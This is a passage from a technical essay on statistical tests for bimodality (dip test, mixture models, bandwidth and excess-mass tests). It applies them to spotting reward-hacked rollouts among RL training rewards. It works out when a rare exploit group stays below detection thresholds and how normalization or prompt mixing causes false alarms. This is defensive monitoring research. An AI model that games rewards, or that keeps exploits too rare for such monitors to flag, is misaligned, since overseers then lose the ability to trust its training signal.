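Another approach is to estimate how many peaks the distribution has and then look for that many groups. Greene and colleagues extend the dip to do this. Their $N$-dip is the distance from the sample's curve to the nearest distribution with at most $N$ peaks. To estimate the 2-dip, they try every way of dividing the sorted sample in two with at least four values on each side. For each division, they calculate the ordinary dip of both parts, multiply each dip by that part's share of the sample, and keep the larger result. The 2-dip is the smallest of these results across all divisions. If the ordinary dip test rejects one peak and the 2-dip test doesn't reject two,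 they estimate that there are two. They calculate the p-values from simulated uniform samples of up to 400 values.

The best division is a candidate for the antimode, but two divisions can tie. For the twelve adjusted rewards, cutting between 3.8 and 4.2 and cutting between 4.2 and 7 both give 0.046, because one stray reward below the high cluster doesn't create a second peak. SCAMP therefore uses the $N$-dip only to count the groups and makes the cut with k-medoids, which keeps each reward close to a central member of its group. Here, k-medoids puts 4.2 with the low cluster.

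SkinnyDip, a 2016 method by Samuel Maurus and Claudia Plant, uses the modal interval from the dip calculation directly. Its one-dimensional routine, UniDip, first tests the whole sample. If the test rejects a single peak, UniDip repeats it inside the modal interval and continues inwards until it reaches a stretch with one peak, which it records as a group. It then looks for more groups on either side. In Leiber's *Source code for clustpy.partition.skinnydip*, the test to the right of a group includes the group itself, because the rewards to the right might have only one peak when tested alone, and the valley appears only if both groups are in the sample.

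UniDip produces intervals instead of a single cut and classes every reward outside them as noise. Bauer and colleagues object that this discards too much of each group's tails. For someone investigating gaming, an unclassified middle can be useful, because the rewards there are the least informative about how the model earned them.

When every reward has to go to one side, Bauer and colleagues' extension, TailoredDip, offers an alternative to cutting at the midpoint. It draws a straight line on the sample's cumulative curve from the end of the left group to the start of the right group, and cuts where the curve crosses that line. If the left group ends at 4, the right group starts at 8, and four rewards lie between them at 4.2, 4.5, 5 and 6.2, cutting at the midpoint, 6, would put the 6.2 in the right group. The line crosses the curve at 7.2, so TailoredDip keeps the 6.2 in the left group,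 whose tail it seems to belong to.

Chasani and Likas compared UniSplit with TailoredDip on 100 simulated datasets from each of ten distributions. They scored the agreement between the recovered and true groups from 0 to 1. UniSplit had the higher average on all ten distributions, though its designers ran the comparison. For one distribution, each dataset pooled 700 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.7, and 500 from another with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Both methods found two groups every time but put some values in the wrong group, so the average scores were 0.78 for UniSplit and 0.71 for TailoredDip.

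### Errors on both sides of the cut

Some of these errors are unavoidable. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for image generators, includes an example with two normal distributions centred at $-\mu$ and $\mu$, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. A cut at 0 leaves a share $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ of each on the wrong side, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When the groups are equal in size, 0 is the antimode, so a cut at a perfectly estimated antimode still misplaces 6.7% of outcomes if the centres are three standard deviations apart.

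Unequal groups make the choice of cut harder. Suppose 700 honest rewards come from a normal distribution with mean 3, and 300 gamed rewards from one with mean 6, both with standard deviation 1. If we knew these distributions, we could calculate the probability that an attempt with reward $x$ was gamed:

$$P(\text{gamed} \mid x) = \frac{0.3\, f_{\text{gamed}}(x)}{0.7\, f_{\text{honest}}(x) + 0.3\, f_{\text{gamed}}(x)}$$

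This is the posterior probability. The equal-posterior threshold is the reward at which this probability reaches one half, which is 4.78 here. No other single cut makes fewer errors on average. In practice, software estimates the shares, means and spreads by fitting a two-component mixture to the rewards.

The antimode is higher, at 5.03. The larger group's tail is still falling steeply at 4.78, where gamed rewards become the more common kind, so the total density keeps falling past that point. Cutting at the antimode misclassifies about 65 of the 1,000 rewards, compared with 60 at the equal-posterior threshold.

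The fewest errors may not be the right goal either. If the analyst plans to remove suspect attempts from training, losing an honest attempt may cost little, while a missed exploit gets reinforced. If the result is a public claim that a model cheats, false accusations may matter more. Let $C_h$ be the cost of flagging an honest attempt and $C_g$ the cost of missing a gamed one. The best cut in this example is

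$$c = 4.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \ln \frac{0.7\, C_h}{0.3\, C_g}$$

| Cut | Position | Honest attempts flagged | Gamed attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best if a miss costs five times as much | 4.25 | 74 | 12 |
| Midpoint of the two means | 4.50 | 47 | 20 |
| Equal posterior | 4.78 | 26 | 34 |
| Antimode | 5.03 | 15 | 50 |
| Best if a false flag costs five times as much | 5.32 | 7 | 74 |

When a miss is weighted five times as heavily as a false flag, the cut at 4.25 has a total loss of 134, compared with 194 for the equal-posterior threshold. A method that only locates the valley can't account for this weighting.

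A fitted mixture can also give two thresholds instead of one, because the posterior can cross one half twice when one group is more spread out than the other. In Chasani and Likas's example with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1, the crossings are at 3.1 and 12.2. Above 12.2, the formula assigns values to the low group again, because that group's wider tail exceeds the high group's narrower one. With rewards, this would class the most extreme scores as ordinary.

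The fit also depends on the assumed shapes. When Chasani and Likas used a standard criterion to select the number of normal components, it gave the correct number for mixtures of two normal distributions. For a mixture of two triangular groups and a flat one, it gave an average of 6.1 components, because approximating each shape took several normal curves.

Mixture models can separate groups that have no valley between them. In Magland and Barnett's simulations with six tightly packed normal groups, a mixture model given the number of groups reached 91% accuracy, while ISO-SPLIT reached 55%. With six skewed groups further apart, ISO-SPLIT reached 94% and the mixture model 82%. Which method works better depends on how much the groups overlap and how close to normal their shapes are, and both are hard to judge from the rewards alone.

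### Rules that always return a threshold

Otsu's rule, a common way to separate light from dark pixels in an image, tries every possible cut and picks the one that minimizes the variance within the two groups. Some cut always minimizes this variance, so the rule returns a threshold for any sample with at least two different values.

When the method is applied to a single normal distribution, it cuts at the mean, and the split accounts for 64% of the variance. For a uniform distribution, the figure is 75%. A split can therefore account for most of the variance even when there is only one group.

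Testing the difference between the groups after the cut doesn't show whether they are separate subpopulations. If we cut 100 normally distributed rewards at their mean, the averages of the two halves will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart. An ordinary t-test will give a statistic of around 13, and values above 2 usually count as significant. The cut creates this difference by putting all the high rewards on one side.

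A test for a second peak therefore has to come first. Adolfsson, Ackerman and Brownstein (2016) argue in *To Cluster, or Not to Cluster* that, for most applications, clustering is appropriate only when the data have cluster structure. If a threshold is set only when a dip test rejects a single peak at the 5% level, at most about 5% of one-peaked samples would receive one, instead of all of them. Pant and Yu's rule for reporting clusters also puts the test first, and it bars even speculation about two clusters when the test doesn't reject.

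A significant dip doesn't guarantee a sensible threshold. Suppose 950 honest rewards have a mean of 3 and 50 gamed rewards have a mean of 7, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density has two peaks, with an antimode near 6. Otsu's rule cuts at 3.6, because dividing the large honest group reduces the variance more than isolating the small gamed one. This cut flags about 257 honest attempts along with the 50 gamed ones.

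The reward-hacking detector in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) has the same bias. It summarises each response by how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely, then sorts these summaries into two groups with k-means, which in one dimension minimises the same quantity as Otsu's rule. A strong language model then inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and labels the group as hacking or not. The method worked well while hacks and honest solutions were both common, but its accuracy fell once hacks made up more than 90% of responses. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to k-means favouring groups of similar size. The method always forms two groups, so it would also divide a set of responses that contained no hacking, and only the inspection of examples could then prevent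 a false detection.

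## How large and how separate a group must be

We can separate groups at a valley in the reward density only if there is a valley. Two groups can overlap so much that their combined density has a single peak, and a group far from the rest can be too small to make the dip significant. We can calculate both the minimum separation and the minimum size.

### When two groups make two peaks

Suppose half of a model's rollouts are honest and half are gamed, and the rewards in each half follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ. Let the two means be 2δ standard deviations apart. Measured from the midpoint, in units of σ, the combined density is

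$$f(x) = \tfrac12\,\varphi(x+\delta) + \tfrac12\,\varphi(x-\delta)$$

where φ is the standard normal density. By symmetry the curve is level at the midpoint, so that point is either a peak or a valley, and the curvature there determines which:

$$f''(0) = (\delta^2 - 1)\,\varphi(\delta)$$

Two equal groups make two peaks only if the density has positive curvature midway between their means. This requires δ > 1, so the means must differ by more than 2σ. If the means are 1.9σ apart, half the rollouts could be gamed and the density would still have one peak.

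Unequal groups have to be further apart, because the larger group's tail can fill in the valley. Let $p$ be the smaller group's share, and put that group on the right. Every peak or valley is a point where the slope of the density is zero, which happens when

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = 2\delta x - \ln\frac{\delta+x}{\delta-x}$$

Two peaks with a valley between them require three solutions. The right-hand side has a local maximum at $x = \sqrt{\delta^2-1}$, and there are three solutions only if the left-hand side is below it:

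$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p} < 2\delta\sqrt{\delta^2-1} - 2\ln\!\left(\delta+\sqrt{\delta^2-1}\right)$$

| Share of the smaller group | Distance between means needed for two peaks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00σ |
| 30% | 2.71σ |
| 20% | 2.98σ |
| 10% | 3.31σ |
| 5% | 3.58σ |
| 1% | 4.09σ |

The earlier example with 700 honest and 300 gamed rewards had means 3σ apart, so it only just qualified.

A very slight second peak is also very hard to detect. For two equal normal groups, the dip of the combined distribution is about 0.005 when the means are 2.5σ apart, 0.017 at 3σ and 0.046 at 4σ. The 5% critical value falls to these levels at sample sizes of roughly 14,000, 1,000 and 120, and with much smaller samples a rejection depends mostly on chance.

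Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, simulated a distribution made up of three groups that has only one peak. Two normal groups each held 44% of the values, with means a little under two standard deviations apart, and a third, broader group held the rest. The dip test rejected unimodality in one of 500 samples of 200 values. Failing to reject was correct because the density has one peak, but an analyst using the test to look for groups would have missed them.

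### The smallest group the dip test can find

Distance doesn't help if the group is tiny. Suppose a share ε of the rollouts is gamed, and the rest have a one-peaked distribution with cumulative curve $U$. If $H$ is the cumulative curve of the gamed rewards, then

$$F(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,U(x) + \varepsilon H(x)$$

We can build a unimodal curve close to $F$ by keeping the honest rewards as they are and spreading the gamed share evenly over a very wide range centred on the honest peak. Across the range where rewards fall, the spread-out share adds almost exactly ε/2 to the cumulative curve, while the real gamed rewards add between 0 and ε. The two curves never differ by more than about ε/2, so the dip can't exceed ε/2, however high the gamed rewards are.

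A narrow, distant group comes close to this ceiling. Let the gamed rewards occupy a band of width $w$ above an empty gap of width $g$. The argument used earlier for two blocks gives

$$D \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{g}{g+w}$$

as long as the honest rewards are not themselves spread very thinly. When the gap is much wider than the band, the dip is about ε/2.

For the test to reject, the dip has to exceed a critical value of $c/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ is roughly one half in the published tables. The group must therefore satisfy

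$$\varepsilon > \frac{2c}{\sqrt n}$$

| Rewards, $n$ | $c$ | Smallest detectable share | Gamed rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.52 | 7.4% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 3.4% | 34 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 1.1% | 109 |

Larger samples can reveal rarer exploits, but the number of gamed rollouts needed for detection grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. An exploit that appears in 2% of rollouts becomes detectable at about 2,900 rewards, by which time the model has used it nearly 60 times. Reading randomly chosen rollouts can be much more efficient. If 3.4% of 1,000 rollouts are gamed, reading 50 of them at random gives about an 82% chance of finding at least one gamed rollout.

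These limits are also optimistic, because the number of gamed rollouts varies from sample to sample. If the true share is 7.4%, about half of samples of 200 rollouts will contain fewer than 15 gamed ones. The share has to be about 10% for a sample to have a 90% chance of containing at least 15.

Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues simulated a distribution like one a rare exploit might produce, with 95% of the values in a broad normal group and 5% in a very narrow one centred 4.7 of the broad group's standard deviations higher. A sample of 200 should contain about ten values from the small group, fewer than the 15 needed. The dip test rejected unimodality in none of the 500 samples. Magland and Barnett's tests on segments at the edges of the sample avoid this limit, since a small group makes up a larger share of a segment than of the whole sample.

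Because the dip is at most ε/2, the share of rewards outside any one-peaked main group is at least twice the dip. If 100,000 rewards have a dip of 0.0125, then at least 2.5% of them come from outside the main group, give or take a small sampling error.

### Large samples and false alarms

*Z-Dip* evaluated the dip test on 1,120,000 simulated samples, 1,000 from each of four distributions at each of 280 sizes between 20 and 5,000. The entries below give the share of samples with a p-value under 0.05.

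| Distribution | Distance between neighbouring means | 20–50 values | 51–100 values | Over 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal group | – | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Two groups, 70% and 30% | 8σ | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Two equal groups | 12σ | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Three equal groups | 7.5σ | 90.0% | 99.9% | 100% |

The high detection rates in these simulations don't show how the test performs on overlapping or rare groups. *Z-Dip* labels the 70/30 mixture "weak bimodal", but its means are 8σ apart, and 2.71σ would be enough to make two peaks. The smallest group in any of the mixtures holds 30% of the values.

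The false alarm rates contradict the paper's claim that the dip test produces more false positives as samples grow. Among the 88,000 normal samples with more than 1,000 values, the rejection rate was zero to three decimal places. The average standardized score fell from −0.75 in the smallest samples to −1.84 in the largest, so the larger samples were further from rejection on average.

For a distribution with a rounded peak, the dip shrinks even faster than the critical value. A skewed distribution with one peak is still unimodal, although the paper also gives slight skewness as a cause of false positives. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues ran the dip test on samples of 1,000 values from ten one-peaked distributions, several of them skewed. At a lenient 10% threshold, the test rejected unimodality in at most 0.2% of the samples from each distribution.

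Large samples lead to rejections even when a real second peak is too small to see easily. *Z-Dip* illustrates this with samples of 1,000 and 100,000 that both have a tiny secondary peak near 0.5. The test rejects unimodality only for the larger sample. That rejection is correct because the second peak is real, although *Z-Dip* treats it as an error. Such a small peak may matter a great deal to someone looking for a new exploit.

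The paper's remedy is to average scores over random subsets, such as 30 subsets of 100 rewards each, so the test can only find groups that would be detectable among 100 rewards. The critical dip at that size is 0.051, so a distant group must contain about 10% of the rewards to be detected, however many rewards there are in total.

Suppose 2,500 of 100,000 rollouts are gamed and score far above the rest. The dip of the full sample is about 0.0125, roughly seven times its critical value of 0.0017. A random subset of 100 will usually contain two or three gamed rollouts, which can account for a dip of only about 0.0125, well below the 0.036 typical of uniform samples of that size. Averaging over more subsets only estimates the same low score more precisely, so the procedure still classes the distribution as unimodal. For monitoring reward hacking, keeping the full sample and reporting the raw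 dip beside the p-value is better.

### Smoothing the rewards

The dip test uses uniform reference samples, which keep false alarms rare but also make it often miss two real peaks in a density. Several other tests are designed to recover some of that lost power.

Bernard Silverman's bandwidth test, from 1981, starts by smoothing the data. It places a small bell curve of width $h$, the bandwidth, over each reward and averages them:

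$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{h}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-r_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th reward, and φ is again the standard normal density. A large $h$ smooths the curve into one peak, and more peaks appear as $h$ decreases. The critical bandwidth is the smallest $h$ that leaves a single peak. Well-separated groups merge only when $h$ is large, so a large critical bandwidth is evidence against unimodality. To get a p-value, the analyst draws new samples from the curve smoothed at the critical bandwidth, rescaled to have the same variance as the data, and computes the fraction of samples whose critical bandwidth is at least as large as the original.

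Isolated extreme values can distort the test's result, because they also take a lot of blurring to merge. Peter Hall and Matthew York showed in 2001 that the extremes, rather than the peaks, generally determine the critical bandwidth when the range of the data is unbounded. They also showed that Silverman's resampling gives the wrong error rate even in large samples. Their version counts peaks only inside a chosen interval and applies a correction factor. It suits rewards on a fixed scale, where the interval is obvious.

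In a well-known application, Silverman's test indicated seven groups of paper among 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, based on their thickness. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found four groups with their own test, and they suspect that a few unusual values in the upper tail produced the extra ones.

### Excess mass and better calibration

The excess mass test draws a horizontal line across the density at height λ and measures how much probability lies above it. If the part above the line has to fit inside a single interval, a two-peaked density loses some of it. The test statistic is the most that a second interval can add, over all heights of the line:

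$$\Delta = \max_\lambda \left\{E_2(\lambda) - E_1(\lambda)\right\}$$

where $E_k(\lambda)$ is the largest excess that $k$ intervals can capture. For a narrow, distant group with share ε, a very low line lets one interval capture the main group and a second capture nearly all of the remaining ε. So Δ is about ε, twice the dip.

The relationship between the excess mass and dip statistics is exact in general, and *Multimode* (2018), which describes an R package of these tests, uses it to speed up the calculation. The excess mass test with uniform reference samples is therefore equivalent to the dip test. Significant results from both tests count as only one piece of evidence, and both miss the same small groups.

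What can be improved is the reference distribution. Cheng and Hall, writing in 1998, used the fact that in large samples from a one-peaked density, the distribution of Δ depends on the density only through its height and curvature at the peak, $x_0$. They estimate

$$d = \frac{|f''(x_0)|}{f(x_0)^3}$$

and draw reference samples from a simple distribution with the same $d$. For a normal distribution, $d$ is 2π. If the estimate is smaller they use a beta distribution, and if it is larger they use a rescaled Student's t distribution. A sample with a rounded peak then has to beat other samples with rounded peaks, which is easier than beating samples from a flat distribution.

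Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues extend this approach by drawing the reference samples from a smoothed version of the data. They smooth with the critical bandwidth, so the curve has one peak, and adjust the curvature at that peak. They compared all of these tests on the same simulated samples. The results below are for 500 samples of 200 values from each distribution, with a 5% threshold.

| Test | One peak hiding two groups | Two equal groups, one very broad | Two equal groups, clearly apart | 5% group, far from the rest |
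|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | 0.2% | 49.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Silverman | 0.0% | 2.6% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| Hall and York | 4.6% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Cheng and Hall | 5.8% | 92.6% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues | 4.4% | 75.2% | 100% | 27.6% |

A rejection is a false alarm in the first column, because the density there has only one peak, and a correct detection in the other columns.

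For the two equal groups when one is very broad, Cheng and Hall's test has 92.6% power, compared with 49.0% for the dip test. Both tests use the same statistic, so the whole gain comes from better calibration, through the reference samples. Better calibration barely helps with the rare group, where the statistic is small.

Hall and York's test found that rare group in every sample of 200 and in 86% of samples of 50, which would contain only two or three values from the group on average. That sensitivity would be useful to someone looking for a new exploit, but a few honest rollouts with unusually high rewards might also produce a positive result.

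The calibrated tests also give more false alarms. Cheng and Hall's test rejected 13.6% of samples of 200 from one single-peaked distribution, and Hall and York's rejected 11.8% of samples of 1,000 from the same distribution. The dip test rejected 0.8% and 0.2%. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues' test rejected between 2.2% and 8.8% of samples of 200 from each of the ten single-peaked distributions, which is closer to the intended 5%.

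For rewards on a known scale, it makes sense to run Hall and York's test alongside the dip test. A rejection by the dip test is hard to attribute to calibration error. If only Hall and York's test rejects, the high-scoring rollouts are few enough to read.

### Shortcuts based on variance and skewness

The bimodality coefficient is popular in psychology because it needs only three numbers, which are the sample size $n$, the skewness $m_3$ and the excess kurtosis $m_4$. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are, and the excess version subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give the formula as

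$$BC = \frac{m_3^2 + 1}{m_4 + \dfrac{3(n-1)^2}{(n-2)(n-3)}}$$

A uniform distribution has a bimodality coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.556, and analysts take higher values as a sign of two peaks. But skewness alone can raise the coefficient. Pfister and colleagues constructed a sample of 100 values with one peak and a long tail. Its coefficient was above the threshold and higher than that of a similar sample with a second peak.

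An exponential distribution, which falls steadily from its highest point at zero, has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. In large samples its bimodality coefficient is (4 + 1)/(6 + 3), or 5/9. If most rollouts fail and a few partly succeed, the rewards could easily have a similar shape.

The coefficient can also miss a real second peak. It is about 0.48 for the distribution with a distant 5% group. Its sampling distribution is unknown, so it can't provide a p-value.

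Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, compared the coefficient with the dip test and a mixture-based measure. They wanted to know when response times can be used to detect two kinds of mental process, a problem much like looking for two kinds of rollout. They started with normally distributed responses and shifted some upwards, testing 1,760 combinations of distance, share shifted, skewness and sample size, with between 250 and 2,000 responses in each.

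The distance between groups always affected detection more than each group's share of the data did. Skewness made the measures more likely to indicate two peaks. The bimodality coefficient and the dip test mostly agreed, with some important exceptions. Pfister and colleagues, who include Freeman and Dale, recommend calculating both and being most confident when they agree. When rewards are skewed, though, agreement adds little, because the coefficient would be high anyway.

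The folding test uses variance instead. Chasani and Likas (2020), in *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data*, describe the idea: choose a pivot $s$, fold the distribution over at that point, and compare the variance before and after:

$$\phi = \frac{\operatorname{Var}|X-s|}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

When the pivot is halfway between two equal groups, folding lays one group on top of the other and the variance falls sharply. The ratio of folded to original variance is close to 0 for two very narrow groups, compared with 0.25 for a uniform distribution and 0.36 for a normal one, both folded at the centre. A ratio below 0.25 therefore suggests more than one peak. Unlike the dip, the method extends naturally to several dimensions, so it could examine rewards together with another measurement, such as response length.

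As Chasani and Likas point out, the test needs a suitable pivot, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, with three equal, narrow groups at scores of 0, 5 and 10, folding at 5 puts the outer groups together but leaves the middle one apart, giving a ratio of 1/3. The best pivot only lowers the ratio to 0.25, the same as for a uniform distribution. The test also does badly with rare groups. For the distribution with a distant 5% group, no pivot gives a ratio below about 0.45, so by this measure it looks less bimodal than a normal distribution.

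### Mixture models and the price of power

The tests so far look for peaks. A likelihood ratio test compares two models instead. It fits one normal distribution to the rewards, then a mixture of two, and calculates

$$-2\ln\lambda = 2\left(\ln L_2 - \ln L_1\right)$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the highest likelihoods that the two models achieve. The mixture has five parameters and the single normal has two, so the mixture always fits at least as well. We need to know how large an improvement would arise by chance. The parametric bootstrap answers this by drawing many samples from the fitted single normal, fitting both models to each one, and counting how often the improvement is as large as the real one.

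Muratov and Gnedin (2010), in *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters*, applied both this test and the dip test to the metallicities of 148 globular clusters in our galaxy. Globular clusters are dense balls of old stars, and their metallicity is their content of elements heavier than helium. The mixture assigned 103 clusters (70%) to a metal-poor group and 45 to a metal-rich one.

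| Test | Reported confidence | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 90% | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio, standard formula | 99.998% | 0.00002 |
| Likelihood ratio, parametric bootstrap | 99.9% | 0.001 |

At the usual threshold, the dip test doesn't reject a single peak, but the likelihood ratio test overwhelmingly rejects a single normal distribution. The bootstrap's 99.9% confidence is more trustworthy than the 99.998% figure, which matches a reference distribution that Muratov and Gnedin say doesn't apply when the groups have different spreads. None of the 1,000 bootstrap samples showed as large an improvement as the real data, so 99.9% was the highest confidence the bootstrap could give.

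The dip test's weak result is unsurprising, because most samples of 148 observations would not lead to a rejection even if the fitted mixture were exactly right. The group means are about 3.4 standard deviations apart, more than the 2.71 that a 30% group needs to produce a second mode. But the mixture's dip is only about 0.009, well below the critical value of 0.042 for this sample size.

The likelihood ratio test gets its extra power by assuming that each group is normal. When that assumption is true, the test can use the whole shape of the data, including the tails and shoulders, to find groups that don't form separate peaks. But it can also reject a single normal distribution when the data have only one group that is skewed or heavy-tailed. Muratov and Gnedin acknowledge that mixture fitting tests for normality more than for unimodality, and that a few bad measurements in the tails can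 cause a rejection in a large sample. Rewards usually have a minimum and a maximum and often pile up near one end, so a significant likelihood ratio on such data is weak evidence of two groups.

Freeman and Dale's simulations illustrate the risk. Their third measure was Akaike's information criterion, which scores each model as $2k - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters, and selects the model with the lower score. The two-component model has three extra parameters, so it has the lower score whenever $-2\ln\lambda$ is greater than 6. By this rule, nearly all of the simulated distributions had two components. Freeman and Dale found that requiring a larger improvement helped, but saw no principled way to choose the threshold in advance.

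To guard against meaningless splits, Muratov and Gnedin also calculate how far apart the fitted groups are:

$$D = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

(This $D$ is not the dip.) They dismiss a split as meaningless if $D$ is below 2. When the spreads are equal, this matches the 2σ condition, so it is the right limit for two groups of equal size to form two peaks. A 5% group needs a $D$ of 3.58 to form a second peak, so a split can pass the check without producing one. A split that fails the check may still come from more than one process.

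Their other check could cause more problems in a search for gaming because it would rule out rare exploits. It requires negative excess kurtosis for two peaks, on the grounds that two populations together are broader and flatter than one. That holds for groups of similar size, but for two normal groups with equal spreads, the excess kurtosis is negative only if the smaller group has more than about 21% of the values. The earlier example, with 950 honest rewards around 3 and 50 gamed rewards around 7, has two peaks but an excess kurtosis of about +2.8, so it would fail the check.

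The gap between the two kinds of test also appears in biology. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic ornaments* (Clifton, Braun and Abrams, 2015) collected 23 data sets on the size of animal ornaments, such as beetle horns. In 13 of them, a mixture of normal distributions fitted better than a single one. Tests that made no assumption about shape rejected unimodality in only seven. Some of the rest may have had two groups but too few animals to show it, and some may have had one group that wasn't normally distributed, but the mixture fits can't distinguish these cases.

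Even when both kinds of test agree, two peaks may come from a single process. Muratov and Gnedin built a model in which all globular clusters form the same way, during mergers of gas-rich galaxies. The model still produced two peaks in metallicity, because a few late mergers between massive galaxies created many metal-rich clusters at once.

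## Rewards gathered during training

Every critical value so far assumes that the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Maechler's manual states this condition, and the uniform samples used to compute the p-values meet it. Rewards from a training run usually violate it because scoring rules produce ties, rollouts come in groups that share a prompt, and the model changes after every update. Any of these can make the dip significant even when the model has not gamed the reward.

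### Ties and ceilings

One example in the manual has the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. The p-value is 0 because four draws from a continuous uniform distribution never have a dip as large as 0.25. As rewards, these values would be two failures and two passes on one problem, which is ordinary.

Scores with more levels have the same problem. A unimodal cumulative curve can jump only at its mode, so the dip is at least half the fraction of rewards that have the second most common score. With 256 rewards, the test rejects unimodality whenever two different scores each occur at least 17 times.

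Suppose a grader gives whole marks from 1 to 5 using a rubric, with shares of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. A bar chart of these marks has one peak, at 3, but the dip is 0.10, which is significant with about 23 or more rewards. Spreading each mark evenly over an interval one mark wide fixes this, because the density then has the same shape as the bar chart. This fix only makes sense when the levels approximate a continuous quantity, because it turns the two spikes of pass-or-fail rewards into a single step, as SCAMP's treatment of them showed.

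Clipping gives many rewards the same value at the end of the scale. If honest rewards follow a normal distribution and the scorer caps them at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, 6.7% of them equal the cap. The dip is then 0.033, which is significant with about 250 rewards. Lowering the cap to one standard deviation above the mean raises that share to 16% but reduces the dip to 0.014, because the cap is so close to the main peak that a unimodal curve with its mode at the cap fits well. Reaching significance then takes about 1,500 rewards.

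Adding several rewards together can also leave gaps in the reward distribution. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Two equally correct answers differ by one point if only one has the right format. If correctness varied little between rollouts, the total reward would have two peaks, and the lower one would consist of answers with formatting mistakes.

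### Small groups and normalized rewards

Testing one prompt at a time keeps the task constant, but GRPO often generates only 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. Pant and Yu call the dip test "usable" from 10 observations and "comfortable" from 16, but these thresholds are too low. With 16 rewards the critical value is 0.116, so the test can't detect a group of fewer than four rewards, even if the group is tight and far from the rest. Maechler's manual gives an example of 100 values from two equal normal groups three standard deviations apart, for which the result is usually not significant.

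Pooling GRPO advantages to get a larger sample is a mistake, because the normalization that puts them on a common scale also changes the shape of the distribution. Liu and colleagues give the simplest case, a group of two rollouts. Rewards of 0 and 1 become advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071, and so do rewards of 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. Equal rewards become 0. A pool of pairs with unequal rewards therefore has two spikes, whatever the original rewards looked like.

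For rewards from a single normal distribution, we can calculate what happens in larger groups. If $G$ is the group size and the formula uses the sample standard deviation, the density of an advantage $a$ is proportional to

$$\left(1 - \frac{G a^2}{(G-1)^2}\right)^{(G-4)/2}, \qquad |a| \le \frac{G-1}{\sqrt G}$$

With groups of three, the exponent is negative and the advantages cluster at the ends, near −1.15 and 1.15. The dip statistic is about 0.06, which is significant with 100 advantages. With groups of four, the advantages are exactly uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, which is the dip test's borderline case. The advantages peak at zero only with groups of five or more.

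Pass-or-fail rewards get worse too. *ThinkPrior* (2026), which predicts how hard prompts are before training, gives the probability that all $G$ rollouts earn the same reward:

$$s(p) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Here $p$ is the chance that one rollout passes. For a prompt with a 10% pass rate and eight rollouts, all rewards are equal in 43% of groups, so every advantage in those groups is 0. In another 38% of groups, exactly one rollout passes, which gives the seven failures an advantage of −0.35 and the success 2.47. Failures with the same raw reward therefore get different advantages in these two kinds of group, and the dip statistic of the pooled values rises from 0.05 for raw rewards to at least 0.167 for advantages.

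Normalization also hides how far apart two rewards were. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), language-model agents received a small extra reward for prediction. When every rollout in a group failed the task, this extra reward could account for most of the differences between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified those differences. Changing the extra reward's weight over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, which reached about 7 to 9 in either direction each time. A trivial difference in reward can therefore look large after normalization, so a dip test should use the raw rewards.

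### Easy and hard prompts in one batch

A batch might contain 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Rewards for each prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 8 for the eight easy prompts and 3 for the eight hard ones. No rollout involves reward hacking, and each prompt's reward distribution has a single peak.

The pooled distribution has two peaks five standard deviations apart and a dip statistic of 0.0725. For a sample of 256 rewards, a dip that large is more than twice the critical value and has a p-value below one in a million. The test result is correct, since the pool does have more than one peak, but the peaks come from the difference between easy and hard prompts.

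An analyst can remove the difference by testing each prompt separately, or by subtracting each prompt's average from its rewards and testing the 256 residuals together. The table compares the three approaches, and its last column gives the fewest rollouts that a tight, distant group would need to be detected.

| Approach | Rewards per test | Dip with no gaming | 5% critical value | Smallest detectable group |
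|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the raw rewards | 256 | 0.0725 | 0.033 | – |
| Test each prompt | 16 | 0 | 0.116 | 4 of 16 |
| Pool the residuals | 256 | 0 | 0.033 | about 17 of 256 |

The dips listed are for the underlying distributions; a sample's dip is always a little above zero. The raw pool has no entry in the last column because it leads to a rejection before any gaming starts.

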